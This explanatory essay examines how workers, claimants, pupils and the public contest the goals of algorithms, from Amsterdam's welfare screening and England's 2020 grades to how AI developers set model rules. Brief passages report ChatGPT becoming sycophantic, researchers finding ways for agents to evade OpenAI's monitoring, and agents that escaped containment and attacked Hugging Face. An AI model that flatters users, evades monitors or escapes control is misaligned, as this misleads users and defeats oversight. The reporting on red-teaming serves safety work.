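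Spain relies on disclosure. Since 2021, companies have had to tell workers' representatives the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm that affects working conditions, hiring or dismissal. The requirement came in a law about delivery riders but applies to every company with such representatives. The representatives cannot veto the system, but they can find out, for example, that an app penalises riders for declining orders on rainy nights, and bargain over it. An individual rider could only suspect the penalty. In December 2021, the delivery company Just Eat and Spain's two largest unions signed an agreement that set up a joint committee on the company's algorithm.

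The Platform Work Directive extends some of these rights to people across the EU who find work through apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A directive does not bind private companies directly, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline has to wait for national legislation.

Platforms must tell workers and their representatives what their monitoring systems are for, which parameters their decision-making systems use, and how much each one counts. They must consult employees' representatives before introducing such a system or changing it substantially. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to help those representatives. Self-employed couriers receive the same information and can have significant decisions reviewed, with a written reply within two weeks, but only employees have the right to consultation.

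Unlike most rights of appeal, the directive also connects individual results with the design of the system. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect the people who work through them, and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions have infringed workers' rights, they must take steps to prevent a recurrence, including changing the system or ceasing to use it where appropriate. An agency under such a duty could not clear 500 wrongly accused claimants one at a time and then run the same ranking the next year. Platforms also may not use automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on employees. A couriers' union could use that rule to challenge an objective such as the shortest possible delivery time, without showing that any rider's score was wrong.

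Workers in other industries may benefit less from recent EU reforms. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime for high-risk products into separate product-safety legislation. EDRi warns that AI in industrial machines can set the pace of work and allocate tasks, and that machinery law was not written to let people contest this. Workers with a works council or a union may have to contest it through bargaining instead.

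Collective bargaining has changed what at least one scoring system rewards. Chicago's teachers went on strike for seven school days in September 2012, partly over a new evaluation system that combined classroom observations with pupils' progress. A statistical model of test results, of the kind later challenged in Houston, supplied part of the progress score. The school district wanted progress to count for more, but the settlement limited it to 30 per cent of the evaluation, the minimum under Illinois law.

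A change in weights like this one can reverse a ranking. Suppose one teacher scores 80 out of 100 for classroom practice and 40 for pupils' progress, while a colleague scores 60 and 80. The first teacher leads by 68 to 66 if progress counts for 30 per cent of the total, but the colleague leads by 68 to 64 if it counts for 40 per cent. Unlike the Houston teachers, the Chicago union did not need to prove the measure irrational, because it was negotiating over the formula, not challenging it in court. It could not remove test results, because the legislature had fixed their minimum weight. Parents and pupils, whose schooling the formula was meant to improve, were not party to the negotiations.

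## What happened when people challenged an AI system's purpose outside the courts?

Chicago's teachers could bargain over a formula because schools cannot open without them. Welfare applicants, pupils and people who walk past police cameras lack that leverage, and few can afford to sue, so they take their objections to officials, elected representatives and the press. In one of the best-documented cases, a council of benefit claimants and their advocates told the city of Amsterdam to stop developing a screening algorithm, but the city continued for another 20 months.

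### Amsterdam consults its benefit claimants

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official interviewed for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and save €2.4 million a year.

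In *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city said it wanted to stop residents from receiving benefits they were not entitled to and running up debts, and to spare honest applicants needless investigation. Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The finished model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of recorded addresses, and flagged those scoring above 0.56.

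The city already had a body that could speak for claimants, the Participation Council, which had up to 15 members drawn from residents and interest groups. A municipal ordinance (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2015) allowed it to advise on policy proposals at an early stage, whether or not officials had asked. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, explaining its purpose, data and bias tests, and two more meetings followed. One member, Anke van der Vliet, who has campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, told the journalists that members wanted to know whether the system would be to their advantage or disadvantage.

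In March 2022 the Participation Council advised the city to stop, for reasons recorded on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam. The council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of fraud. It thought that processing so much personal data to detect a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent. At that rate, about 48 of the nearly 1,600 applications that later went through the city's pilot would have been fraudulent.

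The development team removed age and other variables that might introduce bias, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. These changes dealt with much of the complaint about discrimination. They did little for anyone who objected to the city scoring every applicant to catch three in a hundred, because only dropping or changing that aim could have met the objection. The Participation Council influenced the list of variables but had no visible effect on whether the project went ahead.

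After six months, the council stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the council would probably never have supported Smart Check and that there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may have been right about the council's likely verdict, but if officials treat a refusal as a sign of emotion, a consultation can lead only to amendments. Openresearch.amsterdam later described the council's contribution as "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm.

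### Who decided what counted as fair

When the city tested its original model in May 2022, it had to decide what equal treatment meant. Lighthouse Reports shows that the model could appear biased against either group, depending on the definition. The model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones, which suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3 per cent of the non-Dutch and 39.6 per cent of the Dutch, which suggests bias against Dutch applicants.

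The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. This choice was reasonable, but it was a value judgement, like the choice of a threshold. The share of a group wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the error rate among those flagged. So if the model flags two groups at different rates, it can wrongly flag equal shares of both only if its error rates among those flagged also differ.

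In training, developers then gave less weight to confirmed problems in past applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more weight to those from people with Western nationalities. The gap the city had chosen to measure largely closed, but the gap in error rates among flagged applicants grew. The model also became more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, a group the city had not tested for. Unusually, the city also ran the same bias test on its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

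Amsterdam's elected councillors learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city had set for the start of the pilot. Claimants had already rejected the project before the councillors discussed it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city was informing councillors rather than asking them to decide.

### Two accounts of the pilot

The city and the journalists agree that the pilot ended the project, but disagree about what it found.

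| | Openresearch.amsterdam | Algorithm Register | Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates in 2023 | April to August | April to July | June to August |
| Accuracy | Appeared better than the old method | Better than staff | Hardly different from the old method |
| Burden on applicants | Fewer people wrongly flagged | Fewer needless investigations | More investigations |
| Bias | Inconclusive | More equal than the old method for almost all groups | Women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others |

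The register's favourable claims date from before the pilot and were still there when the city last changed the entry in September 2025. The entry would have misled anyone who consulted it for grounds to challenge a similar system.

Lighthouse Reports has the stronger evidence because it published figures, while the city's page gives only conclusions. But the figures have weaknesses. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned totals, and they could not fully reproduce some of the city's own earlier results. Accounts of the pilot also differ. The Pulitzer Center says a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the old screening entirely, which left the city with no comparison from the same period. If Lighthouse Reports is right, neither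 side can be very sure how the model performed against caseworkers.

Investigations probably increased because the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not necessarily have fixed the reversal of the bias, which was harder to explain.

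Some of the published dates are wrong. The city's page gives February 2023 as the date councillors received the final evaluation, which was before the pilot had begun. The evaluation took place at the end of 2023, so the correct date must be February 2024. A technical briefing followed in March, and the councillors endorsed the decision to stop on 17 April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end of the project in autumn 2024, but the organisation's technical account and the city both date the decision to November 2023.

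### What stopped Smart Check

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city's alderman for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. Earlier that month, Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had advised the city on its algorithms, had recommended ending it. He argued that the system carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He also questioned whether a city should use AI on people as vulnerable as welfare applicants at all.

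The official reason was narrower. The city had required that the system not discriminate, and could not be certain of meeting that condition. Groot Wassink later told councillors that he would have struggled to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Dutch politicians had good reason to worry about this. The tax authority had earlier wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, and the national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

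Smart Check therefore seems to have ended because it failed a test the city had set for itself, at a time when failing was politically dangerous. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. If a second pilot had shown equal error rates, the city would have lost its official reason for stopping, but the Participation Council's objection to screening everyone would have been just as strong. The Participation Council may have helped end the project by making officials more anxious about discrimination. On its page, the city credits the Participation Council with a "crucial role" in development and notes that city councillors' concerns reflected the Participation Council's, but the councillors could have developed those concerns from news coverage.

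The critics also wanted the city to pursue other goals. De Zwart asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Like the underpaid claimants in the invented benefits agency, these people will never be found by a system that screens applications. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to address the rising cost of living, the burden of reporting every change in circumstances, and the distrust they felt from officials. Stopping Smart Check achieved none of this. The city went back to its caseworkers and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. It had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, and IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to meet people in person.

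The Participation Council ended soon after the project did. On 24 January 2024, the city council repealed the ordinance that had created it because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city's executive had proposed the repeal on 12 December 2023, a few weeks after the alderman ended the pilot, but the decision does not connect the two. For the next year, the city consulted claimants' organisations without an ordinance governing the process.

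Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) sets the rules for the Participation Council's successor. The new advisory council has between 6 and 12 members, whom the executive appoints. It can advise on policy but not on individual complaints, the reverse of an ordinary right of appeal. The executive must expressly weigh advice that arrives on time, usually within six weeks, but need not give reasons for rejecting it. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join. According to the explanatory notes, this is to give other people a turn, but it also excludes the members who had learned how to question Smart Check.

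### The 2020 exam grades in England

Pupils in England overturned an algorithm's objective in four days. The government had cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of the pandemic, and the education secretary had directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's algorithm did not use the teachers' grades. It predicted a spread of grades for each school, mainly from the school's recent results and its pupils' earlier attainment, and then allocated those grades according to the teachers' rankings.

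If the algorithm predicted that 10 per cent of a class of 30 would earn an A, the top three pupils in the school's ranking would get one, and the fourth would get a B however good her work was. If she appealed, an honest reviewer would find that the school had ranked her fourth and that the algorithm had allocated the grades correctly. A brilliant pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned the top grade had little chance of getting it. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which were usually more generous. This favoured private schools, which teach more subjects in small groups.

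When the A-level results came out on 13 August, nearly 40 per cent of grades were lower than teachers had proposed. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, defended the results as "robust" and "dependable". Pupils protested in the streets, and some threatened legal action. On 17 August the government let pupils have the grades their teachers had proposed. Scotland's government had abandoned a similar method two days before the English results came out, which made England's position harder to defend.

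A more accurate algorithm would not have resolved the dispute. Teachers had graded about 38 per cent of entries at A or above, compared with about 25 per cent in 2019. Any method that kept the grade distribution steady would have removed top grades from about 13 entries in every 100, and greater accuracy could only have changed which pupils lost them. The government wanted an A to mean the same in 2020 as in other years, while the pupils thought a grade should reflect their own work and not their school's history.

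The government's aim of keeping grades comparable across years was reasonable. Abandoning it made 2020 grades harder to compare with those from other years, and some university courses suddenly had more qualified applicants than places. Public protest favours people who all learn of their loss at the same time. An applicant who had taken her exams in 2019 and then waited a year could also have lost out, but no letter told her so and she had no protest to join.

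Pupils had two other advantages. Teachers' grades were already on file, so the government had a replacement ready, and the minister who had set the objective could withdraw it with an announcement. Pi and colleagues group this case with three others that ended, for similar reasons, within the year they began. In one, Stanford's hospitals used an algorithm to allocate their first COVID-19 vaccines, and it left out most of the junior doctors who were treating patients. The doctors protested, and within days the hospitals apologised and went back to having people decide.

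### How organisations respond

Pi and colleagues studied a wider set of disputes, which helps show how typical these cases are. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", which gave 296 results, and added cases from press reports and two earlier academic collections. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when further cases revealed nothing new, which left 43.

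The challengers were affected individuals, public-interest groups, collectives of workers or professionals, and regulators. Individuals usually acted after a personal loss. Public-interest groups could act on harms spread thinly over many people, and workers often objected before anyone had suffered harm. The researchers counted regulators as challengers where gaps in the law left them with little power over a company. They also sorted organisations' responses into six types.

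| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday, which sells hiring software, argued that only its clients made hiring decisions |
| Deny or play down harm | Arkansas officials pointed to people who had gained hours of home care, when nearly half had lost a substantial number |
| Restrict who can challenge, or how | Google's cloud contract with Israel bars it from withdrawing its services, whatever its employees demand |
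| Justify the system | Ministers called the 2020 exam grades dependable |
| Keep it secret | The insurer UnitedHealth tried to limit what patients suing it could learn about its algorithm |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse staff and continued the monitoring |

The last type is closest to what happened in Amsterdam, where the team made changes and carried on. But the city was unusually open about its model and probably made the changes in good faith, so an organisation can end up with the same outcome without being cynical.

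Five factors influenced how the disputes turned out: how clearly people could trace a concrete harm to someone's decision, whether they formed a visible coalition, how much the organisation stood to lose by giving way, whether anyone could enforce a result, and how the challengers framed the problem. Pi and colleagues found that strength in one did not make up for weakness in another. In Jordan, for example, Human Rights Watch documented that a cash-assistance programme excluded some poor families because it ranked households using indicators such as electricity and water use. The harm was concrete and the campaign was visible, but nobody could compel the government to change the indicators, and it was still using the ranking in 2024.

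Google's employees had mixed results when they objected to the purposes their work served. In 2018 their protests led the company to give up Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. When they later objected to Project Nimbus, a contract with Israel, its terms prevented the company from withdrawing. An organisation that expects a challenge can therefore commit itself to a project in advance, and outsiders may not find out until they ask it to stop.

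Pi and colleagues found that campaigns tended to stall when the harm still lay in the future and the demand threatened something the organisation valued highly. People who contest an objective before launch often face this problem because they cannot yet point to a victim. Missouri's experience suggests one way round it. The state published a new method for deciding who qualified for Medicaid home care before using it. Legal aid groups reviewed the method, a formal audit found systematic errors, and the state delayed the launch. When Missouri adopted the new method in 2024, fewer people lost care than first projected.

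Successful challenges do not always favour disadvantaged groups. New Zealand's health service ordered surgical waiting lists using a score that took ethnicity into account, to make up for unequal access to care. Critics called this discriminatory. An official review, the only detailed examination of the arguments, found the score ethically justifiable. But in August 2024, after a change of government, the health service announced that it would stop using the score and that clinical need should come first. The dispute was over the score's objective itself, and political pressure settled it against the review's conclusion.

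The researchers advise challengers to argue from due process and procedural rights instead of debating technology on the organisation's terms. That approach worked in Houston and Idaho, but it did not change either system's objective. Even a good settlement needs to be enforced, as Idaho had not fully carried out its 2017 agreement by 2026.

Pi and colleagues coded 16 of the 43 disputes as ending with the organisation abandoning the system. This is not a reliable success rate, because one of their sources, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), was a study of algorithms that organisations had given up, so the sample was likely to include an unusual number of victories. The sample also depends on publicity, so it would miss complaints that a manager quietly accepted or ignored, and objections that nobody made because nobody knew what the system was predicting. Pi and colleagues identified their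 five factors from the same cases they used the factors to explain, so other researchers still need to test whether the factors predict how new disputes end.

### Cities that approve police technology in advance

Some American cities require elected officials to consider a surveillance tool's purpose before police use it. In May 2019, after a campaign by 26 local organisations, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to one to stop city agencies from using facial recognition and to require the board's approval for other new surveillance technology. A department that wants such a tool must submit a policy stating the tool's purpose and permitted uses. Residents can speak at public hearings, and the supervisors can reject the request. Oakland and Seattle have similar laws.

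An objector at one of these hearings can argue that the tool's purpose is bad, which is the argument judges have been least willing to hear. She does not have to show that the tool has harmed anyone or breaks a law. However, she has no right to a reasoned reply, and the stated purpose may be so broad that there is little to dispute. Police who describe a camera network as a tool for investigating crime, for example, reveal little about whom it will watch or what its software will look for.

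It is unclear how often councils refuse police requests. In San Diego, a volunteer privacy board advised against streetlights fitted with cameras and number-plate readers in 2023, and the city council approved them anyway. Even a full count of refusals would be hard to interpret. A very high approval rate could mean that councils were rubber-stamping requests, or that police were withdrawing proposals they expected to lose, as Pettit's writers tone down what they expect an editor to cut. To tell which, researchers would need to compare early drafts with the policies that councils approved.

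San Francisco's law has since lost some of its force. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that police had evaded the ban on facial recognition by having other people run searches for them. That March, city voters passed Proposition E, which lets police start using a new surveillance tool and seek approval within a year. By then the department will have paid for the tool and trained officers to use it. When consumer groups challenged facial recognition on São Paulo's metro, the authorities argued that abandoning the system would cost more than keeping it. San Francisco's police will be able to make the same argument to supervisors who are seeing a tool's stated purpose for the first time.

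## Do makers of general-purpose AI let outsiders challenge its goals?

A *general-purpose model*, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, has no list of purposes like the one a San Francisco supervisor can read for a police camera. One model can serve more than a billion people, who use it to write software, talk through a bereavement or draft a loan refusal. The person refused the loan may never have used a chatbot. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that the public affected by a model keeps changing as people find new uses for it, so nobody can list the affected parties in advance.

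### Where a general-purpose model gets its goals

The developer writes down how the model should behave, in a document that Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. The developer then trains the model to behave that way, typically by having people or other models score its answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores are a proxy, so training on them can produce behaviour that conflicts with the document. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot flatter people and agree with them too readily, even though the Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. The company later explained that it had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal.

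Business customers add their own instructions. A gym might tell its chatbot to offer two discounts before cancelling a membership. A member who objects to the offers can't see that instruction. The gym can blame the model for being pushy, and the developer can reply that the gym chose the task, much as Workday argued that only its clients made hiring decisions.

### What the companies asked the public

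In 2023, Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for Claude and propose their own. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, wrote some opening statements. Participants added more than 1,000 others and cast about 38,000 votes. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. About half of the ideas in that constitution were also in Anthropic's own. In March 2024, the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial models.

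OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each one and explained the ranking. One of OpenAI's models then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants had not read. Their rankings agreed with the model's about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed with the model most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

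That 80 per cent is weaker evidence of public support than it sounds. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so its rankings might have matched those of many participants even without guidance from the Model Spec. Ranking four answers is also a poor way to object to a goal. Someone who thinks a chatbot should aim for shorter conversations, so that people spend more time with their friends, can't express that by ranking replies to a single prompt.

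OpenAI's researchers and, separately, a model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. It also warned that it would be less likely to change rules near the top of its hierarchy, especially those it sets for the whole platform. Outsiders have most reason to contest those platform-wide rules, because customers and users cannot override them with their own instructions.

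A sample of 1,000 people is large enough to estimate what most people think, but it can easily miss a small group that a model harms. If a goal seriously harmed one person in 1,000, a random sample of that size would have about a 37 per cent chance of including none of those harmed, and any it did include would be outvoted.

Anthropic replaced its list of principles in January 2026 with a long document explaining how Claude should behave and why. In the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the company said it had sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but it described no public vote. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Within limits that OpenAI sets, its models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of that. This gives great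 weight to the person giving the instructions. The subject of a loan letter has given none and must rely on other values, such as minimising harm. No public survey specifically on the October version had been found by early December 2026.

| | Who set the questions? | Who could refuse the answers? | Could an outsider start a challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exercise, 2023 | Anthropic and its partner, though participants could add statements | Anthropic | No, Anthropic recruited the participants |
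| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal reviewers | No, OpenAI recruited the participants |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anyone can criticise the text, with no right to a reply |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anyone can send feedback, with no right to a reply |

Publishing a model's rules helps outsiders challenge its maker. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a public reference point that people can use to criticise its approach. A critic who finds the model flattering people, for example, can cite the company's rule against it. But someone who objects to the rule itself has nowhere to take the objection.

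### What outsiders would need

AI companies often claim to serve the public interest, but people disagree about what it requires. Cohen and Suzor, drawing on Pettit, doubt that consultation alone can settle that disagreement. Surveys show what a majority prefers, but a majority may not recognise a threat that mainly affects a minority. Group deliberation lets people exchange reasons, but the company usually chooses the participants and the agenda, and an apparent consensus can hide the fact that some people were absent. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews in which AI practitioners reported that commercial labs tend to seek quick, narrow input from the public and seldom involve it in defining the problem.

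Cohen and Suzor argue that contestation requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers and independent sources of information. Groups need to pool money and expertise, and to have recognised ways to take part when companies write, monitor and enforce rules. Campaigners often depend on personal contacts or a public scandal, and companies pay more attention to groups that bring in revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI both consulted people as individuals. An association of disabled people can send either company a proposal, but neither has to consider it or explain a refusal.

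To strengthen such groups, Cohen and Suzor suggest creating cooperatives to bargain with developers over the use of members' data, and letting public-interest groups enforce the terms of governments' AI contracts. The second idea would suit benefit claimants, who have no contract with the developer but could invoke the developer's promises to the agency. It would work only if the contract contained a relevant promise, just as wider standing in court helps only where a law limits what companies may do.

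Under a separation of powers, several partly independent bodies check one another and must explain their decisions. OpenAI's original structure gave a nonprofit board control of the business. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without giving clear and persuasive reasons. Staff threatened to resign, investors pressed for his return, and he soon returned to the job. Cohen and Suzor argue that a body with a simple power to remove someone has little formal incentive to explain how it uses that power. Employees and Microsoft, OpenAI's main financial partner, also had leverage over the board that the public lacked.

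Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's public mission, controls several seats on its board. That divides power at the top, but the public does not choose the trustees. Companies have found it easy to disband or ignore their internal critics. Google dissolved an AI ethics board after staff objected to some of its members, and much of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned when the company failed to consult it about plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. Cohen and Suzor propose protecting people in such roles from arbitrary dismissal, for instance by making the post a legal requirement.

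### Evaluators inside the companies

Current practice comes closest to meeting the third condition, independent information. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

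Outside testing can change what a company does. Earlier in 2026, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. The researchers also found that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores. OpenAI now monitors all such training for its most capable models.

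These evaluators represent their own organisations, and no group of affected people chose them or can require them to investigate a complaint. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for a public authority and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. The evaluators also focus on safety, including whether a model can do something dangerous or escape control, and the gym's pushy chatbot could pass every test of that kind. An evaluator's report could still give a challenger evidence that no outsider could gather.

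### The companies' case for the final decision

Companies have good reasons to keep the final decision. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that survey participants could not judge from individual prompts, such as whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. Channels open to the public also attract organised abuse. In 2016, Twitter users coordinated to make Microsoft's chatbot Tay produce offensive messages, and Microsoft quickly withdrew it. If a public vote were binding, whoever could recruit the most voters might win. People in different countries also disagree about what a model should do. OpenAI argues that no single set of behaviours will suit everybody, and offers personalisation as part of the answer.

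Anthropic explains in its constitution that it claims the final say over Claude's training and oversight because current laws and norms make it the responsible party, not because it has special wisdom. That is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to take the final say away from the company. But legislators can change those laws, and a company that is responsible for a decision can still owe people reasons for it.

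The other arguments are also weaker against a right to be heard, because a challenger has to persuade somebody, which the people who misled Tay did not. A reviewer who knows of hidden risks could cite them in a written reply and leave out details that would help an attacker. Personalisation, like the option to switch feeds, helps only the person who uses it. Apart from the EU's duties on recommender systems and the largest platforms, few laws require a developer to consider anybody else's objection to a model's goals.

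### Who can enforce OpenAI's mission?

OpenAI's founding purpose should be easier to enforce than a document it can rewrite. The founders set up OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to ensure that *artificial general intelligence*, roughly AI as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity. Donors gave money and staff joined on that basis, and the law restricts what a nonprofit may do with its assets.

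If the trustees of a family trust misuse its money, the relatives named in the trust can sue. A charity usually benefits the public at large, so there may be no particular person who has lost money, and letting everyone sue could leave the charity spending its funds on lawyers. The law therefore leaves most enforcement to the state attorney general. The California Court of Appeal (2014) accepted that a trust's fiduciaries or its "direct, identifiable beneficiaries" can sue in some cases, but humanity as a whole is not identifiable in that sense. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

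Outsiders can ask an attorney general to act. In California they can also apply to become a *relator*, a private person who sues in the public's name with the attorney general's permission. In April 2025, the attorney general denied this status to Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Shivon Zilis, a former director, according to the *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) that OpenAI filed in federal court. The next month, OpenAI (2025) wrote to the same attorney general to rebut a petition from other critics. Petitioners can supply evidence and arguments but can't oblige the office to bring a case, so petitioning falls short of standing.

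The attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI's restructuring. The company had planned to end the nonprofit's control of its business. After both offices intervened, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge of a new *public benefit corporation*, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The deal closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not investors' returns. A committee of the Foundation can stop a model's release even when the company's own risk limits would allow it.

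The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires OpenAI to publish a yearly account of its progress towards the mission, make senior staff available to the attorney general every quarter, and give 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to any change in the company's mission or control. These terms give a public official regular access to the company and a chance to object early. But the rule that bars directors from considering investors' interests covers only safety and security. Someone who wanted ChatGPT to aim for shorter conversations would have to convince the directors that chat length is a safety issue, or have them weigh the request against investors' interest in keeping people on the product.

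California also obtained OpenAI's commitment to keep its headquarters in the state, in an agreement that mentions local jobs and tax revenue. Someone in Kenya has no obvious interest in where OpenAI pays taxes. The two attorneys general each answer to one state's voters, which makes them odd representatives for humanity, although no other official had comparable power over OpenAI's structure. The memorandum applies only to its two parties, so it gives others no clear way to enforce its promises.

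Critics of OpenAI have had to rely on monitoring it and complaining publicly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned over the restructuring, published five indicators of whether OpenAI was taking its mission seriously and warned that public advocates would "take notice" if it missed them. A year later, campaigners reported in *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) that only 2 of the Foundation's 11 directors did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had met the requirement for two such directors when the second joined, about six weeks before the deadline, but the other nine were still overseeing a company that they also helped to run.

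### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders had abandoned the nonprofit purpose of his gifts. Federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims he brought on the nonprofit's behalf because he lacked standing to represent it, but she let him pursue claims based on his own gifts. The central question, Fortune (2025) reported, was whether those gifts had created a charitable trust, a binding commitment to use the money for a particular purpose.

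OpenAI argued that Musk had lost his standing by donating through an intermediary. The judge rejected this argument in January 2026 and sent the case to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. She reasoned that accepting it would weaken the enforcement of charitable trusts, according to Finviz's *The Idea Of Elon Musk 'Under Oath' Excites Sam Altman*. Musk could get a hearing about OpenAI's purpose because he had helped fund the organization. A user or a worker displaced by its products could have far more at stake and still have no such claim.

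A donor's interests can also differ from the public's, and Musk controlled a rival AI developer. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) complained that until April 2026 he had sought more than $100 billion for himself. He then asked for any money to go to the nonprofit, and for the court to remove Altman from its board and undo the restructuring. OpenAI replied that California law lets only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general seek a director's removal, and that Musk's plan would displace the two officials who had approved the restructuring. OpenAI was arguing its own case, but it was right that giving private challengers wide powers risks letting a competitor use a charity's mission to manage its rival.

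On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026), so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk announced an appeal, but no ruling on it had been found by early December 2026.

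The attorneys general soon had another reason to examine OpenAI: in July 2026, AI agents running on its experimental models escaped their research environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. California sued in November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

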